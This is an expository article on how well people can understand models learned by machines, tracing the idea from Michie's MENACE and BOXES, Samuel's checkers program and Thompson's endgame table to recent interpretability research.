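# Human comprehensibility of rules and models learned by machines

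## What it means to understand a learned model

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs work out how to do a task from data or practice, rather than following steps that a programmer wrote down. The result is a learned model, which may be a table, a set of rules ("if these conditions hold, then conclude or do this"), a tree of questions, a formula, or a network of simple numerical units. Some learned models fit on an index card, while others contain billions of numbers, and nobody, including the people who built them, can follow how they arrive at an answer. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. A model can also be opaque because its owner keeps its workings secret.

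Donald Michie, a British researcher who built game-learning machines in the 1960s, later argued that machine knowledge should stay inside a "human window", between calculation too heavy for a person to follow and look-up tables too large to take in. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) recounts that in the 1980s he judged learning programs by both the accuracy and the comprehensibility of what they learned. Comprehensibility is how well a person who studies a model can say what it does, predict its outputs or use it on new cases. Newer work mostly uses the word "interpretability", with little agreement on its meaning. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that authors used it for several distinct ideas, often without defining any of them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes it as "an ill-defined concept".

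### Learning, and the test on unseen cases

Most learned models come from examples. Somebody collects training data, which are cases with known answers, such as loan applications with a record of who repaid, and the learning program searches for a model whose answers match the record. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error instead of from known answers. It acts, receives a score (a game won or lost, a machine kept running or not), and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to good scores. Lipton notes that such a program can learn what its own actions cause, but only by experimenting in the world, with real consequences, and that somebody must still reduce the goal to a single number.

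Accuracy on the training data proves little, because a program that merely stored its examples would score perfectly on them but could not classify any others. Researchers therefore hold back some cases, train the program on the rest, and judge it by its accuracy on the held-back cases. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer trained a small neural network to tell Democrats from Republicans by their votes in Congress. Averaged over repeated runs, it correctly classified 97.3% of the training records and 95.7% of those held back. On a harder task, recognising the stretches of DNA known as promoters, the figures were 100% and 94.2%.

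Holte's *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets* names two criteria by which researchers judged learned rules, accuracy on unseen cases and complexity. Accuracy is a useful measure because anyone can compute it for any model. Complexity is also easy to compute, but it is at best a proxy for what a reader can understand.

### One function in four forms

Suppose an alarm should sound when at least two of three sensors, A, B and C, read high. A table can list every possible case:

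| A high? | B high? | C high? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes |

A decision tree, which puts a sequence of questions about a case and gives its answer at the end of the branch reached, needs five questions:

- Is A high?
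  - Yes. Is B high?
    - Yes: alarm.
    - No. Is C high? If yes, alarm; if no, silence.
  - No. Is B high?
    - Yes. Is C high? If yes, alarm; if no, silence.
    - No: silence.

The same function can also be written as a weighted sum with a threshold. Each sensor counts as 1 if it reads high and 0 if it does not, and the alarm sounds if 5A + 5B + 5C is greater than 7.5. One high sensor gives 5, and two give 10, which is enough to pass the threshold. A single unit of a neural network does this kind of arithmetic. The function can be stated in words too, as "the alarm sounds if at least two of the three sensors read high."

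All four forms give the same answer in all eight cases, but each makes different things easy to see. With the table, a reader can check that no case is missing, but has to spot the pattern. With the tree, a reader can decide any one case in two or three questions, but it is harder to see that the sensors count equally, because A is at the top and seems special. The sum makes this equality plain when the weights are equal, but they rarely are after training. A trained unit might hold 4.1A + 5.3B + 4.8C, with a threshold of 7, and a reader would have to add up the pairs to discover that this is the same alarm. Alexander and Mozer, who also use the two-of-three function as their first example, wrote a program that finds the pattern of equal weights nearest to a unit's actual weights and prints the corresponding "at least n of these m" rule.

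The differences in size between these forms grow quickly as sensors are added. For the rule "at least five of ten sensors", the table has 1,024 rows and the smallest decision tree has 461 questions, though no single case needs more than ten of them. The weighted sum has ten weights, and the sentence stating the rule is barely longer than before. This is why Lipton distinguishes the size of a whole tree from the length of one path through it, and why he denies that rules, trees or weighted sums are inherently readable. A long enough rule list or a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

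In psychology, Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, compared diagrams and sentences that were "informationally equivalent", meaning that a reader could get the same information from either. One could still take much more work to use than the other, because a diagram often displays what a reader of the sentences has to compute. Cheng (2002) cites experiments in which restating a problem in a formally identical way made it more than ten times harder to solve. The best form also depends on the task. Colomb (1999) points out that experts may find it natural to state their knowledge as rules, while a table makes it easier to analyse the effect of measurement errors and a tree gives a fast program with a bounded running time. In the alarm example, an engineer who worries that sensor B might misread can compare pairs of table rows that differ only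 in B.

How comprehensible a model is depends on its reader as well as its form. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes expertise in terms of "cognitive chunks", the units into which a person groups information. A clinician can treat a list of diseases as one chunk, "developmental disorders", where a layperson sees separate items. For the same reason, an expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms familiar facts to a smaller one that does not.

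Muggleton and colleagues define a program's comprehensibility relative to a group of people, as the average accuracy with which members of the group can classify new, randomly drawn cases after studying the program briefly and then having it taken away. They tested a version of this measure on 78 cognitive science students, using short logic programs about family trees. Defining "great-grandparent" using only "father" and "mother" takes eight rules, but three are enough with a helper relation that means "parent". The programs used meaningless labels, and the students answered seven questions about each program and tried to say what relation it described.

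Shortening the programs had only a marginal effect, in one condition. Recognising the relation was associated with a much larger difference in scores. On the program for "ancestor", which is short but refers to itself, students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 right answers out of seven, against 3.08 for those who gave a wrong name. Students who are better at logic probably do better at both tasks, so the comparison cannot prove that knowing the name caused the higher scores. It does suggest that the number of symbols in a program is a poor guide to how well a reader will understand it.

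### Four things "understanding" can mean

A claim to understand a learned model may be about the whole model. In Lipton's strict version, a person can hold the entire model in mind at once and, given an input, work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity is so limited that people can only disagree about it by a few orders of magnitude. The three-sensor alarm meets this standard in any of its forms, but the 461-question tree does not.

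It may be enough, though, to understand a single output. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what decided their application, and the single path it followed through a large decision tree can show them. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this local interpretability. It doesn't guarantee that a person will understand the model's next output, and they suggest that global understanding matters more to someone looking for bias or scientific knowledge. An opaque model has no path to read, but a separate method may provide a post-hoc explanation of its output.

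A different claim is that a person can predict what the model will do. Researchers usually call this simulatability (Lipton uses that word for his stricter test), and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how accurately someone given explanations of a model can predict its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a test called forward simulation, in which people see an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In a harder variant, they also see the output and must say what change to the input would alter it. There is no standard way to score these tests. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while an earlier study measured how far people's numerical estimates were from a linear model's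 output.

Predicting a model's output is an attractive test of understanding because it can be measured, but a high score can mislead. If a lender's model rejects nine applicants in ten, someone who always guesses "rejected" will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Reproducing the model's steps may not be enough either. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that a person can observe a transparent process and replicate it without understanding the phenomenon behind it, just as someone who knows no physics can watch an object fall from a table.

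Finally, studying a model may help a person do the task better without it. To test this, researchers can have one group study only examples and another study what a machine learned from those examples, then test both on new cases. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) defines the explanatory effect as the mean score of the group taught by the machine minus that of the group that had only examples. If the averages were 75% and 60%, the effect would be 15 percentage points. It would be negative if the machine's account confused people and lowered their scores. Responses are scored against the true answers rather than the model's, so someone who could perfectly predict a bad model's output would still do badly at the task.

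Philosophers and psychologists draw similar distinctions. Buschmeier (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, separates comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how" to do or decide something, and both can range from shallow to deep. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) adds that understanding how outputs vary with inputs, without knowing how the model works internally, might be enough for most users in many cases. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) treats understanding as having one or more abilities instead of seeking a single definition. That seems the most workable approach, provided that researchers say which ability each experiment tested.

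### Why people want comprehensible models, and why some do not insist

The most common reason for wanting to understand a model is to find errors that accuracy figures miss. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, a real pattern in the records that arose because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. The usual test, on held-back patients from the same records, would have missed the problem because those patients would have shown the same pattern, but a person who could read the model might have noticed it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to current models. It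 argues that understanding a model's mechanism could help researchers trace unwanted behaviour to its cause, detect a faulty process behind an acceptable answer, and foresee failures, provided that the claims they draw from interpretation are falsifiable and reproducible.

People who supervise machines have a more urgent need for understanding. An operator who must take over from an automatic controller in an emergency has little time to find out what it was doing and why. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that a decision made at a bedside or while a plant is running must be understood quickly, whereas a scientist may be willing to spend hours on a model. A form of model that suits the scientist could therefore be useless to the operator.

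Accountability is another reason for wanting to understand a model. Courts have used learned models to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, and lenders use them to grant credit. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that such decisions are fair. European Union rules adopted in 2016 led many authors to speak of a "right to explanation". Lipton argued that if people are to contest decisions, a useful explanation must reason clearly from claims that could be shown to be false, and there must be some way to change the decision if they are.

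Scientists want to learn from a model that predicts well because it may have picked up a regularity nobody knew about. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) defines interpretable machine learning by the human-understandable insights it produces into data, models or outputs. Such insights are hypotheses, since learned associations need not be causal. These associations can even change sign. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has information about old age, infancy and weak immunity.

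The main objection to these arguments is that insisting on comprehensible models may reduce performance. Lipton warns that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model able to match or surpass people on complex tasks. Doctors might trust a transparent model sooner, yet their patients could fare worse than with an opaque model that predicted better. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who favour interpretability, accept that some systems don't need explanations, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long study and use have shown that the system works. Their examples include sorting mail by postal code and preventing aircraft collisions.

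Replacing a network with a rule reduced accuracy on one of Alexander and Mozer's two tasks but not on the other. On the congressional votes, their program turned the network into a rule of the form "at least five of these six votes, or one particular vote on a seventh bill". The rule classified 95.9% of unseen records correctly, compared with 95.7% for the network. On the DNA task, a single "at least five of" rule replaced the network, and accuracy on unseen cases fell from 94.2% to 87.6%.

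## Machines that learned games and pole balancing, 1961 to 1968

In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a machine that filled in a table of moves by trial and error as it played noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). He had no computer available, so he used matchboxes and coloured beads. He had come to the subject from biology, and he took the terms "reward" and "punishment" from experiments on animal learning. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes the machine, which he called MENACE (Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine).

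### MENACE: one box for each position

MENACE always moved first. Each matchbox stood for one position that the first player could face, with a drawing of the position on the front. Positions that were rotations or reflections of each other shared a box, which reduced the number of boxes to 287 by Michie's 1963 count, the one used here. His 1968 paper on a later machine gives 288, and *MENACE*, a web page by someone who built a working copy, gives 304.

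Each box held beads, with a different colour for each square the machine could move to. Where symmetry made two squares equivalent, only one of them had a colour, so the box for the empty board held three colours, one each for a corner, the middle of a side and the centre. To get the machine's move, its human operator found the box for the current position, shook it and tilted it forwards. The beads ran to the front, where a V-shaped partition caught the first to arrive, and that bead's colour gave the move. The chance of a move was therefore the share of beads in the box that had its colour.

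After each game, the operator adjusted the beads in the three or four boxes that had supplied moves. In the first tournament, the operator added three beads of the colour played to each of these boxes after a win, and one after a draw, which counted as a good result. After a defeat, the operator removed from each box the bead that had determined its move.

Michie wanted late moves to change faster than early ones, since the most recent choice is the most likely cause of a defeat. He therefore started each colour with four beads in the box for MENACE's first move, three in boxes for its second, two for its third and one for its fourth. In the opening box, which held twelve beads, a defeat after a corner opening lowered the chance of another corner from 33% to 27%, and a win raised it to 47%. In a fourth-move box with three colours, a win raised the chance of the same move from 33% to 67%.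 A defeat there removed the only bead of that colour. MENACE could then never make that move from that position again, because a colour gained beads only after being drawn.

Michie played the first tournament against MENACE himself, and after about twenty games the machine was drawing consistently. The British Library's *Biology in machine intelligence* describes MENACE as capable of learning to play a perfect game. Michie's results from a computer simulation were more mixed. He had a Ferranti Pegasus 2 programmed to play both sides, at about a game a second. Either side could learn or play at any chosen standard. The program stored odds instead of beads and multiplied the odds after each game. For example, a move with a probability of 2/5 had odds of 2 to 3, and a multiplier of 2 after a win changed them to 4 to 3, or a probability of 4/7.

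When both sides learned, they reached near-expert play within a few hundred games. A side that learned against an opponent moving at random improved but did not become infallible in either of two runs. Learning this way is much harder because the learner meets far more of the possible positions. Michie attributed the remaining errors to reinforcements that were too strong, so that the machine settled on some moves too early and never entirely unlearned them. He then changed the program to compare each result with a weighted average of past results, so that it would reward a draw after a string of defeats and penalize one after a string of wins.

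Anyone can open one of MENACE's boxes, count the beads and see how likely each move is from the position that box represents. But no box contains general advice for noughts and crosses, such as "block a line of two". To find out whether MENACE had learned to block, a person would have to find every box in which the opponent threatened to win and check that the beads for the blocking move outnumbered the others. Even then, the bead counts would show only that MENACE usually blocked, not that the threat was the reason.

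### BOXES: balancing a pole with 225 settings

Michie had noted in 1963 that his scheme needed a task with few enough choice-points to list one by one. Pole balancing does not meet that condition as it stands. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a short track, and the controller can only push the cart left or right. A run fails when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of the track. Four numbers describe the situation at any moment: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each can take any value in a range, so no finite list can cover every situation.

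In *BOXES: An Experiment in Adaptive Control* (1968), Michie and Roger Chambers divided each range into zones to make a finite list of combinations. They used five zones for position, five for angle, three for velocity and three for angular velocity, giving 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 combinations. Each combination had its own box, as in MENACE, but the boxes were storage locations in a computer, and the cart and pole were simulated. *BOXES*, a page from the University of New South Wales, describes the program as one of the first examples of reinforcement learning.

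Each box held one setting, left or right, instead of beads. Whenever the cart and pole were in the situation a box covered, the program pushed the cart in that box's direction. The setting stayed the same throughout a run. The program recorded the time of each entry into the box and waited for the run to fail.

Each box also kept four running totals, a "life" and a "usage" for left and the same pair for right. Usage was the number of times the system had entered the box with that setting, and life was the total time from those entries to the failures that followed. Dividing life by usage gave the average time the system survived after entering the box with that setting.

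Choosing the setting with the better average would be simple, but it has two weaknesses. Early runs happen while most other boxes still have poor settings, so they are a bad guide to how a setting performs later. The program therefore multiplied all the totals by a constant, DK, after each run, and older evidence gradually faded. The other weakness is that one unlucky early run could turn a box against a setting that it had hardly tried. To prevent this, the program compared the settings by a value that also included a target:

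value = (life + K × target) / (usage + K)

The effect is the same as adding K imaginary entries that each lasted as long as the target. Michie and Chambers based the target on the average length of recent runs, so it rose as the whole system improved. In their experiment, DK was 0.99 and K was 20.

Suppose a box is set to left. Its left life is 1,000 and its left usage 20, while its right life is 500 and its right usage 10. The next run enters the box at times 50 and 120 and fails at time 200. The run lasted 150 steps after the first entry and 80 after the second, which adds 230 to the left life and 2 to the left usage. With a target of 150, the update is as follows.

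| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Old life | 1,000 | 500 |
| Old usage | 20 | 10 |
| Life × 0.99 | 990 | 495 |
| Usage × 0.99 | 19.8 | 9.9 |
| New life | 990 + 230 = 1,220 | 495 |
| New usage | 19.8 + 2 = 21.8 | 9.9 |
| Average (life / usage) | 56 | 50 |
| Value, with K = 20 and target 150 | 4,220 / 41.8 = 101 | 3,495 / 29.9 = 117 |

Left has the better record, but the box switches to right. The target is far above both averages, and the twenty imaginary entries raise right's average more because right has only 9.9 real entries, compared with 21.8 for left. The calculation therefore favors the less-tried setting. With these totals, any K above about 1.2 would cause the switch.

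The box can later switch back to left. Suppose the target stays at 150 and every later run enters this box once, 30 steps before the run fails. The value of right falls steadily as the poor results build up, while the left totals fade and the value of left rises slightly towards the target. After seven such runs, the value of left is about 102.6 and the value of right about 101.8, so the box chooses left again.

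Michie and Chambers reported four test runs of the learning program, with widely different results. In one balancing attempt the program made more than 72,000 decisions before it failed, or about an hour of control at some 20 decisions a second. That attempt proved that 225 left-or-right settings were enough to keep a pole up for a long time. Because the four runs varied so much, the attempt gives little evidence of how soon the method would usually find settings that good.

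A person can read a BOXES table more directly than a row of matchboxes, because each box is a rule. For example, one rule might be "if the cart is near the left end and moving slowly, and the pole leans right and is falling further, push right". The usage totals also show how much experience each rule is based on, so a reader can discount a box that the system has rarely entered.

The 225 rules are harder to understand together. No single box shows whether the controller lets the pole lean in order to bring the cart back from the end of the track, because that manoeuvre takes many decisions in many boxes. The totals also don't explain why a setting is good. The time from an entry to the failure depends on every later push, so a box can acquire a long life for left mainly because the boxes that usually follow it have good settings. If those settings change, the same push may stop working.

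Michie and Chambers were writing about adaptive control. They did not present any of this as a fault or argue that people should be able to understand what the program had learned. That concern came later. Michie (1982) named intelligibility to the user as a further aim of machine learning in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2*. Other researchers drew short, readable rules from BOXES tables.

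### Samuel's draughts program: weights on named features

Arthur Samuel of IBM had already worked on draughts (checkers), a game with too many positions to list. He estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10^40 choices of move. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that a program could learn to play better than its author after 8 to 10 hours of machine play.

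Samuel chose a game that many people knew, partly so that they could understand the program's behaviour. He was thinking of its moves, but the numbers it learned turned out to be fairly readable too.

The program looked several moves ahead, scored each position it reached, and assumed that each side would choose its best move. Samuel tried two ways of improving it. In one, rote learning, the program stored the positions it met with their scores, which in effect let it look further ahead when it met them again. After saving about 53,000 positions, it played the opening very well, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that improving the middle game significantly would take at least twenty times as many positions.

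His alternative, which he called learning by generalisation, scored each position with a weighted sum of features instead of storing positions. The features included the number of squares a side could move to, the number of kings it had in the centre, and whether it still held its back row. Samuel fixed the weight given to being ahead in pieces, because that defined the program's goal. He supplied 38 other features, of which the program used 16 at a time and kept 22 in reserve.

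After each move the program compared its first score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, which was likely to be more accurate. Features that had counted in the position's favour needed more weight if the later score was higher and less if it was lower. The program tracked how often each feature pointed in the right direction and set the weights from that record. It sent features that kept coming last back to the reserve list. During practice one copy of the program, Alpha, went on learning while another, Beta, played with fixed weights. When Alpha did well enough, Beta copied Alpha's weights.

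Samuel could print what Alpha had learned as a list of names and numbers. After 42 games in his second series of tests, the term with the largest weight combined mobility with control of the centre. Its weight was four times that of the next term, kings in the centre. A draughts player could question the choice of either term. But six of the twelve leading terms were yes-or-no combinations of two other features, so a reader would need Samuel's definitions to interpret them.

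A readable list of weights could still be unstable. In Samuel's first series of 28 games, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point. Two returned to the top with their signs reversed, so that what had counted for a side now counted against it. A player who studied the weights after one game could have drawn the opposite lesson a few games later. Samuel made several changes for the second series, including bringing in new terms less often, and the weights became much steadier.

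### Signature tables: better agreement with masters, harder to read

By 1967 Samuel's program was learning from recorded games between masters, at 300 to 600 moves a minute. For each feature, it counted the alternatives to the master's move that scored lower on that feature (L) and those that scored higher (H), and used (L − H) / (L + H) as the weight. A feature that was always highest for the master's move would get a weight of 1, and a useless one would get 0. The program calculated separate weights for six phases of the game, defined by the number of pieces left on the board.

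Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* prints the weights his program used in a match against the world champion, W. F. Hellman, who won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game across the board. The weight on GUARD, which measures control of the back row, rises from 0.33 in the first phase to 0.81 in the fifth. In the last phase, GUARD is missing from the 19 leading features. A player can recognise the reason, since a side guards its back row to stop the opponent from making kings, and by the end of a game the kings are usually on the board. The weights do not fully show what matters, however, because the program calculated each one separately and so gave full credit to two features that measured nearly the same thing.

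Samuel objected that the weighted sum treated features as independent. Holding the back row might help a lot in some positions and little in others, depending on who controls the centre, but a weighted sum adds the same amount for it every time. He replaced the sum with the "signature table", based on a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In an early version, a table covered five related features, each scored +1 if the program's side was ahead on it, −1 if it was behind and 0 if the two sides were level. A position might be recorded as "+ − 0 − −". The table had an entry for each of the 3^5 = 243 possible patterns, so the program could learn a separate value for every combination. Later versions arranged the tables in three levels. One version divided 27 features among nine first-level tables. Their outputs, each reduced to one of five grades,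 went in groups of three to three second-level tables, whose outputs went to a final table that gave the score.

Samuel compared this arrangement with a weighted sum of the same 27 features. He measured how often each method rated the master's move above the alternatives, almost always without looking ahead. The scale ran from −1 to 1, and ties counted against the program. The weighted sum levelled off at 0.26 after about 50,000 moves, while the signature tables kept improving until they reached 0.48 at about 175,000. At those scores, the tables rated the master's move above 74% of the alternatives, and the weighted sum rated it above 63%.

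The better-performing tables were much harder to read than the sum. The sum had 162 weights, one for each feature in each phase, and Samuel had named every feature. The tables had 1,663 entries for each phase, or 9,978 in all. Each entry in the nine first-level tables still had a meaning in draughts, because it stood for a particular pattern of features. A second-level entry stood for a combination of grades, such as "grade 2 from the first table, grade −1 from the second, grade 0 from the third", and a reader would have to trace each grade back to all the patterns that could produce it. Samuel changed both the form of the model and the number of parameters, so the comparison cannot show whether a readable model with a few well-chosen combinations would have done as well.

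The program's better agreement with masters did not bring it lasting success in play. In a draft epilogue to his two papers, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), Samuel wrote that his hopes for signature tables "were never realized". Even players below master level found weaknesses in the program and steered it into positions it handled very badly. His measure of agreement was an average over positions from master games, where nobody was looking for those weaknesses.

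Several masters said the chief defect of Samuel's program in the mid-1960s was its lack of a fixed strategy. A good player might notice an advantage on one side of the board and spend several moves building on it. Samuel agreed that his program treated each position as a new problem. He tried to give it some continuity by finding its strongest and weakest groups of features in the current position and doubling their influence while it looked ahead. The results were disappointing, and he dropped the idea for the time being. He suspected that his groups did not match the strategic ideas players used.

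He also noticed that the masters who beat the program had all asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who failed to win tended to be in awe of it and made little attempt to understand it. Stronger players may be more curious, so this does not prove that understanding the program helped anyone beat it.

By 1983 Samuel thought he had left out the most useful source of knowledge, the masters' reasons for their moves. He had given the program only the moves they chose, and he called its progress under those conditions "more a triumph of brute speed than an indication of any essential merit". Masters found it hard to explain why a chosen move was good, since it was often only the least bad of several. He proposed asking them instead why the rejected moves were bad, which they could often answer at once.

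## The argument that machine knowledge must fit the human mind, 1977 to 1984

In 1977 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, demonstrated a program that played the defending side of one chess endgame perfectly. Unlike Samuel's draughts program, it did not use masters' moves, and it could not explain its own. Donald Michie based much of his case for comprehensible machines on the games two masters played against it.

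### Thompson's table

In this endgame, a king and queen play against a king and rook. The side with the queen can force a win from all but a few positions, and masters expected to do so against any opponent. Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, describe the table that Thompson brought to a conference in Toronto. It gave a move for each of the roughly four million possible positions.

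The program had calculated these moves backwards from the end of the game rather than learning them from examples or from play. Such a calculation begins with positions where the outcome is settled because the rook's side has lost its rook or is in checkmate. The program finds every position from which the queen's side can reach one of these in a single move. It then finds the positions in which every move by the rook's side leads into that set. It repeats the two steps until it finds no new positions. Each winning position then has a known distance from the end, so the program can store the quickest win for the queen's side and the longest resistance for the rook's side.

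Arithmetic gives roughly the size that Michie and Johnston report. Four different pieces can stand on 64 squares in about 15.2 million ways. With no pawns on the board, rotations and reflections of a position are equivalent, as they were in MENACE's boxes, which leaves about 1.9 million arrangements. Either side may be to move, which doubles the count to about 3.8 million positions.

Thompson invited two International Masters to play the queen's side: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion. Every position was a win for them, yet they failed to win after many attempts. Players learn to keep the king and rook together in this endgame because the rook seems to need the king's protection, but the program repeatedly separated them and still escaped. When the masters wanted to know what it was trying to do, Thompson couldn't explain, and the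 program gave no explanation, so the only answer to such questions was "It's in the table."

Other strong players had the same trouble. In ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, a witness recalls players at a New Jersey tournament who called the win easy and then failed repeatedly. The American grandmaster Walter Browne took up the challenge in 1978, from a position he could have won in 31 moves. After 45 moves he saw that he would not finish within the 50 the rules allowed, and conceded a draw. He studied the endgame, played again later that month from a different position, and this time captured the rook on the fiftieth move. *Browne v Belle*, by DavidMMIX, highlights the last 16 moves of that win, in which Browne repeatedly left the defender with only moves that made its position worse, and recommends the tactic to other players.

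Berliner and Day had played against the table in Toronto without studying the endgame afresh, so their failure showed that masters' knowledge of it was incomplete, but not that people were unable to learn more. Judging by his second game, Browne evidently learned more within weeks, although two games from different starting positions are weak evidence of how much. But he had to work out the useful ideas himself, because the table did not contain any.

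### Between too little and too much

Michie and Johnston argue that the table lacked the terms in which players think, such as goals, risks and themes. A master might say that White must now drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, but an entry in the table gives only the move to make in one particular position. They imagine a chemist who identifies compounds with an equally vast table. If the chemist asks why a reading indicates a particular substance, the only answer is that the table pairs the two. Knowing how the table was compiled would not help much either.

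Programs that search are at the opposite extreme. Thompson had also built one of these, a chess machine called Belle, which examined several million possible future positions before each move. According to Michie and Johnston, it could beat 499 out of 500 of the world's chess players. A search program can, in principle, fully explain a move by printing every position it examined and the score it gave to each, but nobody could take in the printout.

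A look-up table needs a large memory and very little processing, while a search needs a lot of processing and little memory. Michie and Johnston call the table "shallow" and the search "deep", and they put the "human window" in a narrow band between them. Inside the window, both the amount of reasoning and the way the program stores its information are on a human scale. They treat a program's power separately, since a program anywhere on this range may be good or bad at its task. Some look-up tables are small enough for a person to take in, such as the 225 settings of BOXES, which a person could read in a few minutes.

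Michie (1982) had already used the phrase in the subtitle of his second paper on game-learning. In that paper he compared the time and memory required by search, look-up and a decision tree learned from examples. The examples came from another chess endgame, king and rook against king and knight. Masters easily recognised the relevant patterns, but Michie considered them effectively impossible to program by hand. The learned tree was therefore interesting as a possible compromise that needed fewer resources than search or look-up and was closer to the form in which a person might hold the same knowledge.

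### How much a person can take in

Michie and Johnston list estimates of the brain's capacity to show what "human scale" means. They say the estimates could be wrong by about 50 percent. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives.

| Capacity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Information through any one input or output channel | 30 bits a second |
| Information a person can have stored explicitly by the age of 50 | about 10 billion bits |
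| Mental discriminations during intellectual work | 18 a second |
| Items held in short-term memory | 7 |
| Time to reach a "chunk" in long-term memory | 2 seconds |
| Recall of successive elements within a chunk | 3 a second |

These limits are why nobody plays chess as Belle did. Even if judging a position took only one discrimination, a person making 18 a second would need more than 15 hours to judge a million positions, and could judge only 3,240 in three minutes. With only seven items in short-term memory, the person would also lose track of the tree almost at once. A strong player must therefore have some way of ignoring nearly all the positions that the machine examines.

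The same figures are much less useful for explaining what went wrong with Thompson's table. A king and queen have at most 35 moves between them, so 6 bits, which can distinguish 64 alternatives, are enough to record any move. The table's four million entries therefore hold 24 million bits. A person reading 30 bits a second could finish the table in 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days without sleep. The table would fill about a four-hundredth of the lifetime store.

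Reading is easier than remembering. Michie and Johnston assume that people can memorize information about as fast as they can calculate, which is surely too optimistic for millions of unconnected moves. But the table's size cannot be the whole explanation. Berliner and Day could have read a single entry in a fifth of a second and been no closer to knowing why the move was right.

People needed concepts that applied to many chess positions at once. An idea such as "drive the king to the edge" gives a reason for a move and saves memory by replacing many separate entries. A chunk in long-term memory can do both only if its contents belong together. The limits on human memory and speed therefore matter mainly because they force people to rely on concepts. A program without matching concepts will be hard to follow even when its separate answers are short.

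The estimates do not show where the edges of the window are. Michie and Johnston give no test for whether a particular program is inside it, and their scale of memory against processing cannot provide one, because a program of moderate size and speed could still use categories that meant nothing to its users.

### Why a friendlier screen would not be enough

Designers could add clearer displays or a facility for tracing a program's steps if the trouble lay in how it communicated, but Michie and Johnston expected little from such additions when the underlying representation was alien to the user. They compared them to giving powerful telescopes to people in Dover who want to see the Eiffel Tower, which is hidden by the curvature of the earth. In Thompson's case, a better display could have shown the recommended move more clearly, but it could not have shown a plan because the program had none.

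Their remedy was to change how programs solve problems so that a user could recognise the pieces of knowledge inside them. They saw expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of rules, as a start. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, Michie (1985) would not call a program an expert system unless it could justify its decisions in terms an expert could relate to. He accepted that a program that gave good decisions without such justification might still be valuable.

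Such a program repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions match a description of the current case, chooses one, and carries out its action, such as drawing a conclusion or asking the user a question. If the user asks why, the program can display the rules that led to the action. Michie called this a somewhat trivial but quite effective form of explanation. Its advantage is that it shows the rules the program actually used, but this does not help a user who doesn't understand a term in them.

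Michie and Johnston go too far when they say that machines' mental structures must change because people's cannot. Browne's progress suggests that a player can acquire new concepts for an endgame. People also learn unfamiliar ways of thinking when they study mathematics or medicine. To support their argument, Michie and Johnston need only claim that people acquire such concepts slowly and that an operator cannot acquire them during an emergency.

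### Should machines work in whatever way is efficient?

Michie and Johnston gave the name "technomorph" to someone who thinks machines should solve problems in their own way. Brains and computers have very different strengths, so the best method for one is rarely the best for the other. Anatoly Karpov, then the world chess champion, could not hold a million positions in his head, and meteorologists cannot solve a weather model's differential equations mentally. The technomorph sees no reason for a programmer to copy these limitations.

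They conceded that this was right if the only aim was to make the best use of the machine. But computers kept getting cheaper and people did not, so they argued that it made sense to give up some machine performance to save people time and confusion. They thought a merely clever machine that commercial pressure had made efficient and incomprehensible was a more immediate danger than the "ultra-intelligent" machine that futurologists discussed.

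Falling hardware costs weaken the objection when a readable program gives the same answers as an opaque one but takes ten times as long, since the delay may become unimportant. They do not help when the readable program gives worse answers. Michie and Johnston name the weather equations as a representation that people cannot work with, but a forecaster who replaced them with a few intelligible rules might miss a storm. Samuel had met the same difficulty when his signature tables outperformed his more readable weighted sum.

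Cheaper hardware made comprehensibility affordable, but it also made opaque methods more attractive. Michie and Johnston warned that falling memory prices would tempt people to build enormous tables in many fields. Opaque systems would therefore become more common unless buyers or regulators asked for comprehensible ones.

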